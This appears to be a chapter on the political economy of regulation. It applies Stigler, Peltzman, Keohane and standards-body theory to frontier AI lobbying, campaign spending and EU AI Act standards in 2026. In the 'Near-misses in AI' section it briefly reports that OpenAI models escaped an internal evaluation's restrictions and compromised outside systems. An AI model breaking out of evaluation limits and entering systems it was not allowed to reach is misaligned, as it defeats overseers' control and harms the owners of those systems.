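Stigler tested the argument on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. He related each state's limit to the number of trucks per 1,000 people in farming, the average length of a railway haul, and the share of highways with a good surface. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, railways feared them mainly on short hauls, and the public worried about damage to roads. As expected, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail hauls were longer and where roads were better, and all three relationships were statistically significant.

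Stigler's second test used the year in which each state first licensed an occupation, such as barbering. Larger occupations have more votes, and occupations concentrated in cities are easier to organise, so both should have obtained licences earlier. The results were weak, since over half of the coefficients were not significant, but all nine significant ones had the expected sign. When Stigler pooled the occupations, size had no clear effect (*t* = 0.59), but urban concentration did (*t* = 4.00). The pooled coefficient implies that an occupation with ten percentage points more of its members in large cities obtained licensing a little over a year earlier.

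Both results also fit a public-interest explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, describe an alternative from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Sparsely populated states tend to have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a government that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Likewise, licensing may have come first where many people bought a service from strangers and needed protection from bad practitioners the most. Adding population density to the trucking regression would help separate the two explanations.

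Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. This favours Stigler, because a truck does the same damage to the road in both cases. However, the truckers were the regulated industry, and they lost. The case supports the claim that organised interests obtain rules, but not the narrower claim that an industry obtains the rules that govern it.

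Later events fit Stigler's theory less well. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, removing the kind of protection that Stigler thought incumbents would keep. It had also adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry fought. The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), judged that the theory fits trucking and licensing but does not easily explain this newer "social regulation".

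### Peltzman's correction

Peltzman had already revised Stigler's theory, in which one group wins the political auction and everyone else pays. His *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) showed that a regulator seeking as much support as possible will not give any group everything it wants.

Let *p* be the regulated price and π(*p*) the industry's profit at that price. The regulator's support is *M*(*p*, π(*p*)). It falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because producers are grateful. Write *M*ₚ for the change in support when the price rises slightly and profit stays the same, and *M*_π for the change when profit rises slightly and the price stays the same. At the best price, a small increase gains as much support from producers as it loses from consumers:

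*M*ₚ + *M*_π π′(*p*) = 0, so π′(*p*) = −*M*ₚ / *M*_π.

Since *M*ₚ is negative and *M*_π is positive, the right-hand side is positive, so profit must still be rising with price at the price the regulator chooses. That price is therefore below the monopoly price, where profit stops rising. It will also be above the competitive price as long as a small increase from the competitive price gains more support than it loses.

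For example, suppose a product costs 2 to make and consumers buy 10 − *p* units at price *p*. Profit is (*p* − 2)(10 − *p*), which is zero at the competitive price of 2 and peaks at 16 when the price is 6, the monopoly price. If the regulator gains one unit of support for each unit of profit and loses four units of consumer support for each unit of price, its best price is 4, where profit is 12. If it loses no consumer support, its best price is 6. If it loses eight units instead of four, its best price is 2.

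The same algebra applies to safety if *p* measures how lenient a rule is, provided that leniency raises profits and worries voters. An incident that makes voters care more should then lead to a stricter rule, even if the industry is as rich and well organised as before. Stigler's simpler auction model predicts this only if the public outbids the industry altogether. Peltzman also noticed that new regulation often arrives in industries with fast-growing demand or productivity, because growth gives a regulator more to distribute. Electricity in the early twentieth century and airlines in the 1930s were examples, and frontier AI would also fit this description.

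### What governments want from each other

No authority can impose rules on all countries, so demand for international rules has to come largely from governments. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, asked why governments would want a regime when they could make agreements one at a time. A regime is a lasting set of principles, rules and procedures for an area such as trade.

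Keohane started from the economist Ronald Coase's result that parties whose actions harm one another can bargain to an efficient outcome if liability is clear, information is perfect and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions. A regime is useful to governments if it brings them closer to any of the three, although Keohane thought regimes did much more to lower bargaining costs and improve information than to establish legal liability.

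A regime saves more in bargaining costs when governments need more agreements. Suppose each separate agreement costs 10 to negotiate, while an agreement within a regime costs 4 and setting up the regime costs 30. For *n* agreements, the regime is cheaper when 10*n* exceeds 4*n* + 30, which happens from the sixth agreement onwards. Keohane therefore expected more demand for regimes where issues are numerous and closely connected, which he called high issue density.

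Governments hesitate to sign a deal when the other side knows more than they do, just as buyers hesitate over a used car. A partner may also make a promise it does not intend to keep or cannot keep. These problems are acute in frontier AI. A government without a leading developer has little independent knowledge of what the newest models can do, and a government that promises restraint may not know what its own companies are training. Keohane's account implies that such governments should want shared testing methods and incident reports even before they agree on limits.

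However, a need for an institution does not produce one. If 20 governments would each gain 5 from a regime that costs 30 to set up, the total gain is 100, but no government will pay for it alone. Keohane acknowledged that regimes do not arise spontaneously and that an entrepreneur, usually a government, must expect to gain more than it spends. He also warned that showing that an institution is useful does not explain why it exists. High issue density can even make a regime harder to supply, as the many linked questions did in the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s.

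His account therefore describes when governments would welcome a regime better than it predicts whether they will get one. It is also easy to confirm if one looks only at existing regimes, since almost any institution is useful for something. A fair test must include unmet needs, as with the crash-test dummy that American and European participants agreed on but regulators did not adopt.

### Disasters, patchworks and rivals

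A disaster can create demand for regulation among people who would otherwise have stayed quiet. Stigler's argument relies on voters finding it too much effort to learn about a rule, and he accepted that politics would be more responsive to them if information were easier to get. News coverage of an oil spill or a plane crash gives them information with little effort. But it rarely explains what a good rule would look like, so organised groups may still write the text once the public has demanded a rule. The political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods argue that broad demand also needs an institution open enough to respond to it.

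Firms may ask for a single rule when they already face several different ones. If 20 states each require a different report that costs $1 million to prepare, a developer saves money if one national rule replaces them and costs less than $20 million to follow. A firm that objects only to the differences between state rules should therefore accept a national rule considerably stricter than any one state's, but firms that oppose the rules themselves will ask the national government to abolish them and put little in their place.

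Firms may also want a rule that costs them money if it hurts their rivals more. Suppose a safety rule costs every firm $10 million a year, whatever its size. A rival that made $8 million a year in profit before the rule leaves the market. If its former customers bring the largest firm more than $10 million a year in extra profit, the largest firm gains from the rule. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

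In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) review the evidence that regulation can benefit some firms by burdening their competitors. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and called this predation. W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, presumably because the expense of complying now kept newcomers out.

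Carpenter and Moss object that neither finding shows what the firms intended. Almost any rule benefits someone, and the cotton-dust standard may have survived through inertia or because the public liked it. Regulatory capture is the control of rule-making by a narrow group at the expense of wider interests. Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone alleging it should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move. They admit that this demanding test may miss some real cases.

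### Near-misses in AI

Demand for AI rules grew during 2026 without a disaster on the scale of a major oil spill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a shift in Washington from April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* recounts that in July, OpenAI models got round the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also reached computer systems of the Australian and Canadian governments.

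On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Several signatories had campaigned for such rules long before, so the incidents strengthened their case more than they changed their views. The officials who changed their position are stronger evidence that events created demand.

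### What developers have asked for

The largest developers now ask for regulation, but they differ over its form. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company endorsed the federal FRONTIER Act. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

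The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI each sent to California's governor in October. Both companies wanted independent evaluation and wider reporting of incidents. Anthropic proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model. OpenAI preferred requiring developers to build and use emergency shutdown mechanisms. It added that a developer cannot always shut down independent copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

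Anthropic was also showing members of Congress a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block the model. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

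The company proposed different rules for paying evaluators in California and in Congress. It asked California to pay them from a common fund run by the state, so that no developer would pay its own examiner. Its federal draft let developers pay auditors directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, as Business Today reports in *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The difference may reflect a judgement about what Congress would pass. It also shows that a company's general support for regulation is a poor guide to which rule it wants.

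Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion, left out some of what the company wanted, and could be improved. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules.

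### Money and votes

Investors and individual executives have been more active in elections than the companies. They have worked mainly through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and, for some donors, from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

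| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| **Prominent donors** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million); other AI safety advocates |
| **Spending on the 2026 midterms** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
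| **Candidates elected** | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where the networks spent more than $20 million for and against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost with 35 percent of the vote to the winner's 39, although his supporters had the larger budget.

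That victory also hurt the winning side, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Polls support that explanation. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC survey in which 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 percent did not. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote.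 That figure probably overstates demand for safety rules, because it combines AI with data centres, and HR NEWS attributes much of the opposition to data centres to electricity bills. HR NEWS also reported before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

The network that wanted stricter rules outspent the industry's side, contrary to what Olson's argument would suggest, though its donors were also a small, committed group and not the general public. The retreat after the New York primary fits Peltzman better than Stigler if voters' growing hostility caused it. A shortage of money is probably not the main explanation. Leading the Future lost some expected donations, but NDTV Profit reports that it had announced $140 million in commitments, far more than it is known to have spent. Still, a group that mainly wants to prevent legislation may not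 need to win close races. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so friendly members in safe seats may be enough.

### The campaign to override state law

Much of this spending concerned federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology groups argue that differing state rules are too burdensome. If they objected only to the differences between states, they should accept a strict national rule.

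A wish for fewer rules explains the early campaign to pre-empt US state AI laws better than a wish for uniform ones. In 2025 its supporters tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws without first establishing a national safety standard, and Congress left pre-emption out of two bills. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* describes a leaked draft executive order from November 2025 that would have created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When the White House renewed its call for pre-emption in March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported praise from the technology industry and venture capitalists, and criticism from state lawmakers.

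In June a bipartisan group in the House published a 269-page draft that would override some state laws but create federal ones in exchange, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written.

Anthropic's position is closer to what a firm that wanted uniform rules would say. Cimino maintained that Congress should override state AI safety laws only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The blogger thezvi quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that the draft contained no such standard. Cimino also gave a reason for pre-emption unrelated to compliance costs: some members of Congress are reluctant to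 pass any AI bill that does not constrain regulation. A developer that wants a federal law may therefore accept pre-emption partly to win their votes.

### Do large developers want to burden smaller rivals?

Large developers have a plausible commercial motive to demand regulation. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of these open-weight rivals are Chinese, and they are cheaper. OpenAI reportedly supports a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety views are sincere but that their commercial interests are hard to ignore. A strict duty to shut down dangerous models would hurt open-weight developers most, since they cannot recall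 copies that other people run.

The details of the companies' proposals are mostly evidence against the idea that large developers want regulation in order to keep out competitors. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A start-up below those thresholds would gain an advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI asked California to assign shutdown duties according to what each company controls, so an open-weight developer would not have to shut down models it has no control over. The large developers also disagree about independent evaluators, which would be odd if they all saw evaluation as a useful barrier. OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against strict rules, even though OpenAI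 is an incumbent.

The chip restrictions are the best evidence for the rivals' accusation because they would weaken competitors, but many people with no stake in OpenAI accept the national-security rationale for them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the accusation remains unproven, because the companies' motives are unclear and Congress has not adopted their proposals.

There is better evidence that developers want to limit their own exposure. Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold for blocking a model, requires a judge's approval, and bars every federal agency except the Commerce Department from intervening. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the power to block a model might rarely apply. These provisions would protect a large developer from the government even if it had no small rivals. The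 evidence of an attack on rivals would be stronger if a large developer lobbied to lower the size thresholds, or to impose duties that only a company with closed models could meet.

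## Who supplies rules, and when supply is captured

A rule that many people want still needs an institution that can write it, keep it up to date and get others to follow it. The supply of rules is an institution's capacity and willingness to do this, and it has four parts. Expertise means knowing the technology well enough to write a rule that works. Procedure is a settled way of proposing, criticising, approving and revising a text. Legitimacy means that people who took no part in the drafting accept the institution's right to draft. Enforcement is the ability to punish breaches or reward compliance.

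Rules differ in how much enforcement they need. MCP, the protocol for connecting AI models to tools, needs hardly any, while a rule on testing for dangerous capabilities needs a great deal. The companies that the testing rule would restrain also have much of the expertise needed to write it.

### Open and closed institutions

Stigler expected industries to routinely capture their regulators. Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), asked when capture happens and how to prevent it. They considered international institutions especially vulnerable because many are less transparent than national ones and less accountable to journalists and public officials. Their framework combines how open the institution is with how broad the demand for rules is.

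An open institution announces what it is working on, hears the people affected and lets them challenge the result. A closed one meets in private and hears from a few members. Demand is narrow if only a small group with a large stake presses for a rule, and broad if many groups press for one and keep pressing until it is in force.

| | Narrow demand | Broad and sustained demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed institution** | Pure capture | Capture, with concessions to outsiders |
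| **Open institution** | Capture in practice, despite open procedures | Rules that serve the common interest |

In the top left cell, a small group writes the rule to suit itself and everyone else bears the cost. If the public becomes angry but the institution stays closed, the same insiders still control what the rule says, though they may make some concessions to calm their critics.

The bottom left cell is less obvious because it shows capture in a formally open forum. *The Politics of Global Regulation* argues that such a forum is inaccessible in practice without broad demand. A right to comment on a draft is of little use to people who have never heard of the draft or cannot afford to send anyone to the meetings. Preventing capture therefore requires both better procedures and broad demand, since a public campaign on its own will win only concessions.

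Broad demand also depends on three conditions. First, people need to know how the present rules harm them, which they often learn from a disaster. Second, they need organised advocates, who may be campaign groups, officials or companies. Mattli and Woods paid particular attention to companies that have reasons to oppose the dominant firms, such as business customers, newcomers that the existing rules shut out, and firms that already face strict rules at home and want their rivals to face them too. Third, the advocates need a shared idea of what a better rule would be, because otherwise the industry's draft may be the only one available.

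The framework is easy to misuse because an observer who already knows that a rule turned out well can always find some broad demand behind it. A fair test would rate the institution and the demand before looking at the rule.

### Shipping safety

Samuel Barrows's chapter in the book, on shipping safety, describes a case that was close to pure capture. A merchant ship must follow the safety law of the country where its owner registers it, and some countries competed for registration fees by enforcing that law lightly. A United Nations agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, set international rules through treaties that generally took effect only after countries with a large share of the world's shipping had ratified them. Countries with big registers could therefore hold up a treaty, and few people outside the industry paid attention.

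In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. The spill provided information about the danger, and coastal governments and their voters advocated port state control, the idea that a port should inspect visiting ships whatever flag they fly and detain the dangerous ones. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports.

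The advocates bypassed the closed institution by using authorities that answered to the people whose beaches the oil had covered. Shipping therefore moved slowly towards the common-interest cell. In December 1999 another tanker, the *Erika*, broke in two off the same coast, and the European Union tightened its rules again. Power also explains part of the change, since shipowners could not avoid European ports.

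### Callers, makers and targets

In an ordinary market, the person who demands a good also pays for it and uses it, but rules often work differently. Büthe (2010), in *Private Regulation in the Global Economy*, proposes a model "beyond supply and demand" that separates those who call for a rule, those who make it, and those who are supposed to follow it, though these groups may overlap.

In the shipping case, coastal populations called for inspections, port authorities made the rules, and shipowners were the targets. When AI developers agree on testing practices among themselves, the makers and the targets are the same companies, whoever called for the practices. Supply meets demand in both cases under Mattli and Woods's table, but Büthe's distinction raises the separate question of why targets comply once a rule exists. Shipowners complied because a port could detain their ships, whereas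 a developer that helped write a voluntary practice may comply because it likes the practice and may stop when it no longer does.

### States, firms and civil groups

Abbott and Snidal, in another chapter of the same book, sort rule-making schemes by who controls them, using a triangle with states, firms and civil groups at its corners. A government regulation sits at the state corner, a company's own code of conduct at the firm corner, and a campaign group's list of demands at the civil group corner. Schemes shared by two kinds of actor lie along the edges, and those shared by all three lie in the middle.

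The triangle is useful because making a rule involves setting the agenda, negotiating the text, putting it into practice, monitoring it and enforcing it. Firms have technical expertise and can change their own operations, but outsiders have little reason to trust what they report about themselves. Civil groups are more independent but can't run a factory or a computing cluster. States can punish, but mostly within their own borders. Since no single type of actor has everything a scheme needs, Abbott and Snidal expect schemes that combine them to do better.

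American chemical companies adopted the industry's Responsible Care programme after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At that time the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

Actors who create a scheme together must bargain, however, and firms often have the stronger position because they can set one up alone. Environmental groups and timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. The American paper industry soon launched a competing programme under its own control. If a campaign group asks for too much, companies may therefore leave for an easier scheme.

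### Why governments delegate

Governments often have the authority to write technical rules but delegate the work to private bodies because, as Büthe and Mattli explained, regulators lack the staff and technical knowledge. Delegation also means that companies pay for most of the experts' time, a committee can revise its text without new legislation, and membership can extend to countries outside the government's jurisdiction. The government can also blame the committee if the rule proves unpopular.

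Delegation creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. The committee (the agent) may want something different from what the government (the principal) wants, and the committee knows more about the subject. The European Union has elaborate controls for this. Its executive, the European Commission, sends standards bodies a formal request that lists the legal requirements to cover. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its officials attend the AI committee's meetings as observers but do not draft the standards. The Commission then reviews the finished text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law.

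Citation turns the text into a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply, so a public authority that disagrees must prove that it does not. The final review is therefore important, but a government that delegated because it lacked expertise may struggle to judge the result. The government also cannot cite a text that the committee has not finished.

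### Forum shopping

Companies can often choose which body, or forum, will approve their work. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In the model, a sponsor owns a technology whose quality users cannot judge, so it seeks a forum's endorsement. Some forums consider only users' interests, while others also give weight to the sponsor's profit and will endorse weaker technologies. Users know how lenient each forum is, so the sponsor picks the most lenient one whose endorsement they will still believe.

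For example, suppose the technology's net benefit to a user is equally likely to lie anywhere between −8 and 4. The average is −2, so nobody adopts it without an endorsement. A forum that cared only about users would endorse it if the benefit was at least 0, which happens a third of the time. A forum friendlier to the sponsor might endorse anything above −4, which happens two-thirds of the time. Technologies it endorses have an average benefit of 0, so users are just willing to adopt them. With a cut-off of −5, the average would fall to −0.5, and users would ignore the endorsement. The sponsor therefore chooses the forum with a cut-off of −4.

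More generally, if the highest possible benefit is *H* and the forum's cut-off is *c*, the average benefit of an endorsed technology is (*c* + *H*)/2. The most lenient believable cut-off is −*H*, which makes the average zero. A less promising technology, with benefits between −10 and 2, needs a forum with a cut-off of at least −2. The weaker the technology, the stricter the forum its sponsor has to accept. A sponsor can make a more lenient forum believable by offering concessions. If the first sponsor cuts its royalties by 1 per user, the range of benefits becomes −7 to 5 and a cut-off of −5 becomes believable.

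Lerner and Tirole later tested these predictions with Benjamin Chiao on a sample of standards organisations. As expected, organisations friendlier to sponsors required fewer concessions from them, and sponsors took better technologies to friendlier organisations.

In the paper's model, forum shopping is less of a concern because users' scepticism limits how lenient a forum can be. That protection depends on poor quality harming the users themselves. If an AI model serves its buyers well but could help a stranger build a weapon, buyers have little reason to discount an endorsement from a forum that ignores the danger. The developer can then choose the forum that is most lenient about harm to outsiders and lose few customers.

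### Who supplies rules for AI

Four kinds of institution now supply most of the international rules and technical guidance for advanced AI. The table compares what each contributes.

| Supplier | Who controls it | Strongest in | Weakest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC's joint AI committee | National standards bodies | Procedure, legitimacy | Speed, enforcement |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI companies | Expertise | Independence, enforcement |
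| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US government | Expertise, public consultation | Enforcement |
| AI safety and security institutes | Their governments | Expertise independent of developers | Enforcement, formal procedure |

The ISO and IEC committee is the most productive. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counted 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026. The published standards cover subjects such as terminology, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. Guidance on the risks of generative AI was still in development, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

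The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets out how an organisation should govern its AI work, including how to assess risks, assign responsibilities and audit itself. Outside auditors can certify organisations that follow it. Its users include Anthropic and the Indian technology company Infosys, but Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of who adopts which standards, so nobody can say with confidence how far it has spread. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the auditors, which suggests the committee expected a substantial market for certificates.

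Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It belongs at the firm corner of Abbott and Snidal's triangle. Its technical reports draw on knowledge that a national standards committee would struggle to get, but its members decide what to publish about practices they will have to follow themselves. It is a closed institution in Mattli and Woods's terms, so outside pressure could be expected to win concessions at most.

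NIST has long experience in measurement but no power to regulate AI companies. Its "zero drafts" project collects comments on a preliminary text before NIST submits the text to a formal standards committee. This lets people contribute without joining the committee. Some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that they would have no real influence without full participation.

Britain created the first government AI safety institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. These bodies employ specialists who test advanced models, so governments need not rely entirely on developers' accounts. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In a pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean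 institutes tested the same Meta model and compared their methods. In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The new name describes a narrower task that theory suggests is also easier, because agreeing on how to measure a capability is mostly a coordination problem. Deciding what a developer must do about a bad result is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and the network has no power to impose an agreement on that.

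### What 50 interviews found

Roberts and Ziosi (2025) included people who adopt standards and people at rival institutions among their 50 interviewees, because those who write standards have an interest in defending their own organisations. The interviewees respected ISO and IEC for their procedures and reputation, but gave several reasons for the low adoption of international AI standards. Many adopters felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from standards bodies, consortia and government institutes. Certification was also a problem, because a certificate for a language model may lose its value when the developer updates the model.

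Several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards committees. They had no tradition of taking part and little reason to start, since language models work without a standard on bias, unlike early internet products, which needed common protocols. Developers put their effort into faster institutions instead. This is consistent with forum shopping, but interviewees mostly attributed it to a lack of time and incentive. The evidence that developers were seeking lenient rules would be stronger if they avoided strict forums even when these were quick and easy to join.

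Some older technology companies were very active. Interviewees said these companies placed experts on several countries' national committees and so influenced more than one vote. One said that company-funded representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Members from poorer countries often abstained. The committee is formally open, with 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but judging by these accounts, it is closer to Mattli and Woods's bottom left cell than its membership suggests.

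An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Special procedures can shorten this, but they involve less scrutiny and so increase the risk of corporate capture. Wider participation can lengthen it, and some interviewees complained that new members reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. Mattli and Woods's framework treats openness as a protection against capture, but these complaints show that it can also cause delays, which are a problem when the technology changes every few months.

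Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal standards bodies write higher-level standards for well-established problems, especially management processes that auditors can certify. Consortia and government institutes would write the detailed specifications, such as benchmarks and test methods, and revise them often. The two groups would work together through formal links. The engineering consortium MLCommons already has a liaison with the ISO and IEC committee, but the government institutes' links with the committee appeared weak.

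They rejected the idea that newer institutions should replace the old ones altogether, because harm-limiting standards need outside pressure, which formal standards bodies can provide through their existing certification schemes and links to regulators. Such a replacement did happen with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO's attempts largely failed, but internet protocols are compatibility standards rather than harm-limiting ones.

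The proposal deals sensibly with the need for speed, but it could move the most important decisions to the least open institution. Suppose an ISO standard requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a suitable benchmark, and a consortium of developers writes the benchmark. The consortium then decides how demanding the rule is, while the ISO standard gives the benchmark legitimacy. The danger would be smaller if government institutes wrote the tests, or if the standard set conditions for who may write them.

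The interviews also concerned only one case, fairness in large language models, which Roberts and Ziosi do not present as representative. Fairness is unusually hard to standardise internationally because countries disagree about what it means. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that a system following this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Countries probably disagree less about whether a model should help someone make a biological weapon, so consensus may be easier there. Speed would be at least as much of a problem, because the relevant tests become outdated as models improve.

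### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Act therefore depends on two private organisations of national standards bodies, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, which agreed to write these standards through JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. General-purpose models fall under separate duties, for which the EU has a voluntary code of practice.

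The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. It asked for ten sets of documents, on risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request on 23 June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later. It also asked for progress reports every three months. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline as well. The Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" at a committee meeting that November, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

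By then the two organisations had changed their procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. If a draft did well in the enquiry, when national members and the public comment, it could skip the final vote. The committee would then leave any remaining comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that these measures could undermine consensus.

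The table gives the latest known stage of the main standards. The letters "prEN" mark a draft.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved in June 2026; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent for enquiry in May 2026; German consultation ended on 11 November |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent for enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
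| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Dataset quality | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its governance, documentation and control of a system throughout the system's life. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "this standard changes everything", but the standard did not yet have its full legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that effect to October, when the Commission cited the standard. The delays also affected the cybersecurity draft, which reached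 the enquiry stage more than eight months late, according to a catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026).

The delays led the European Union to change the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the two original dates.

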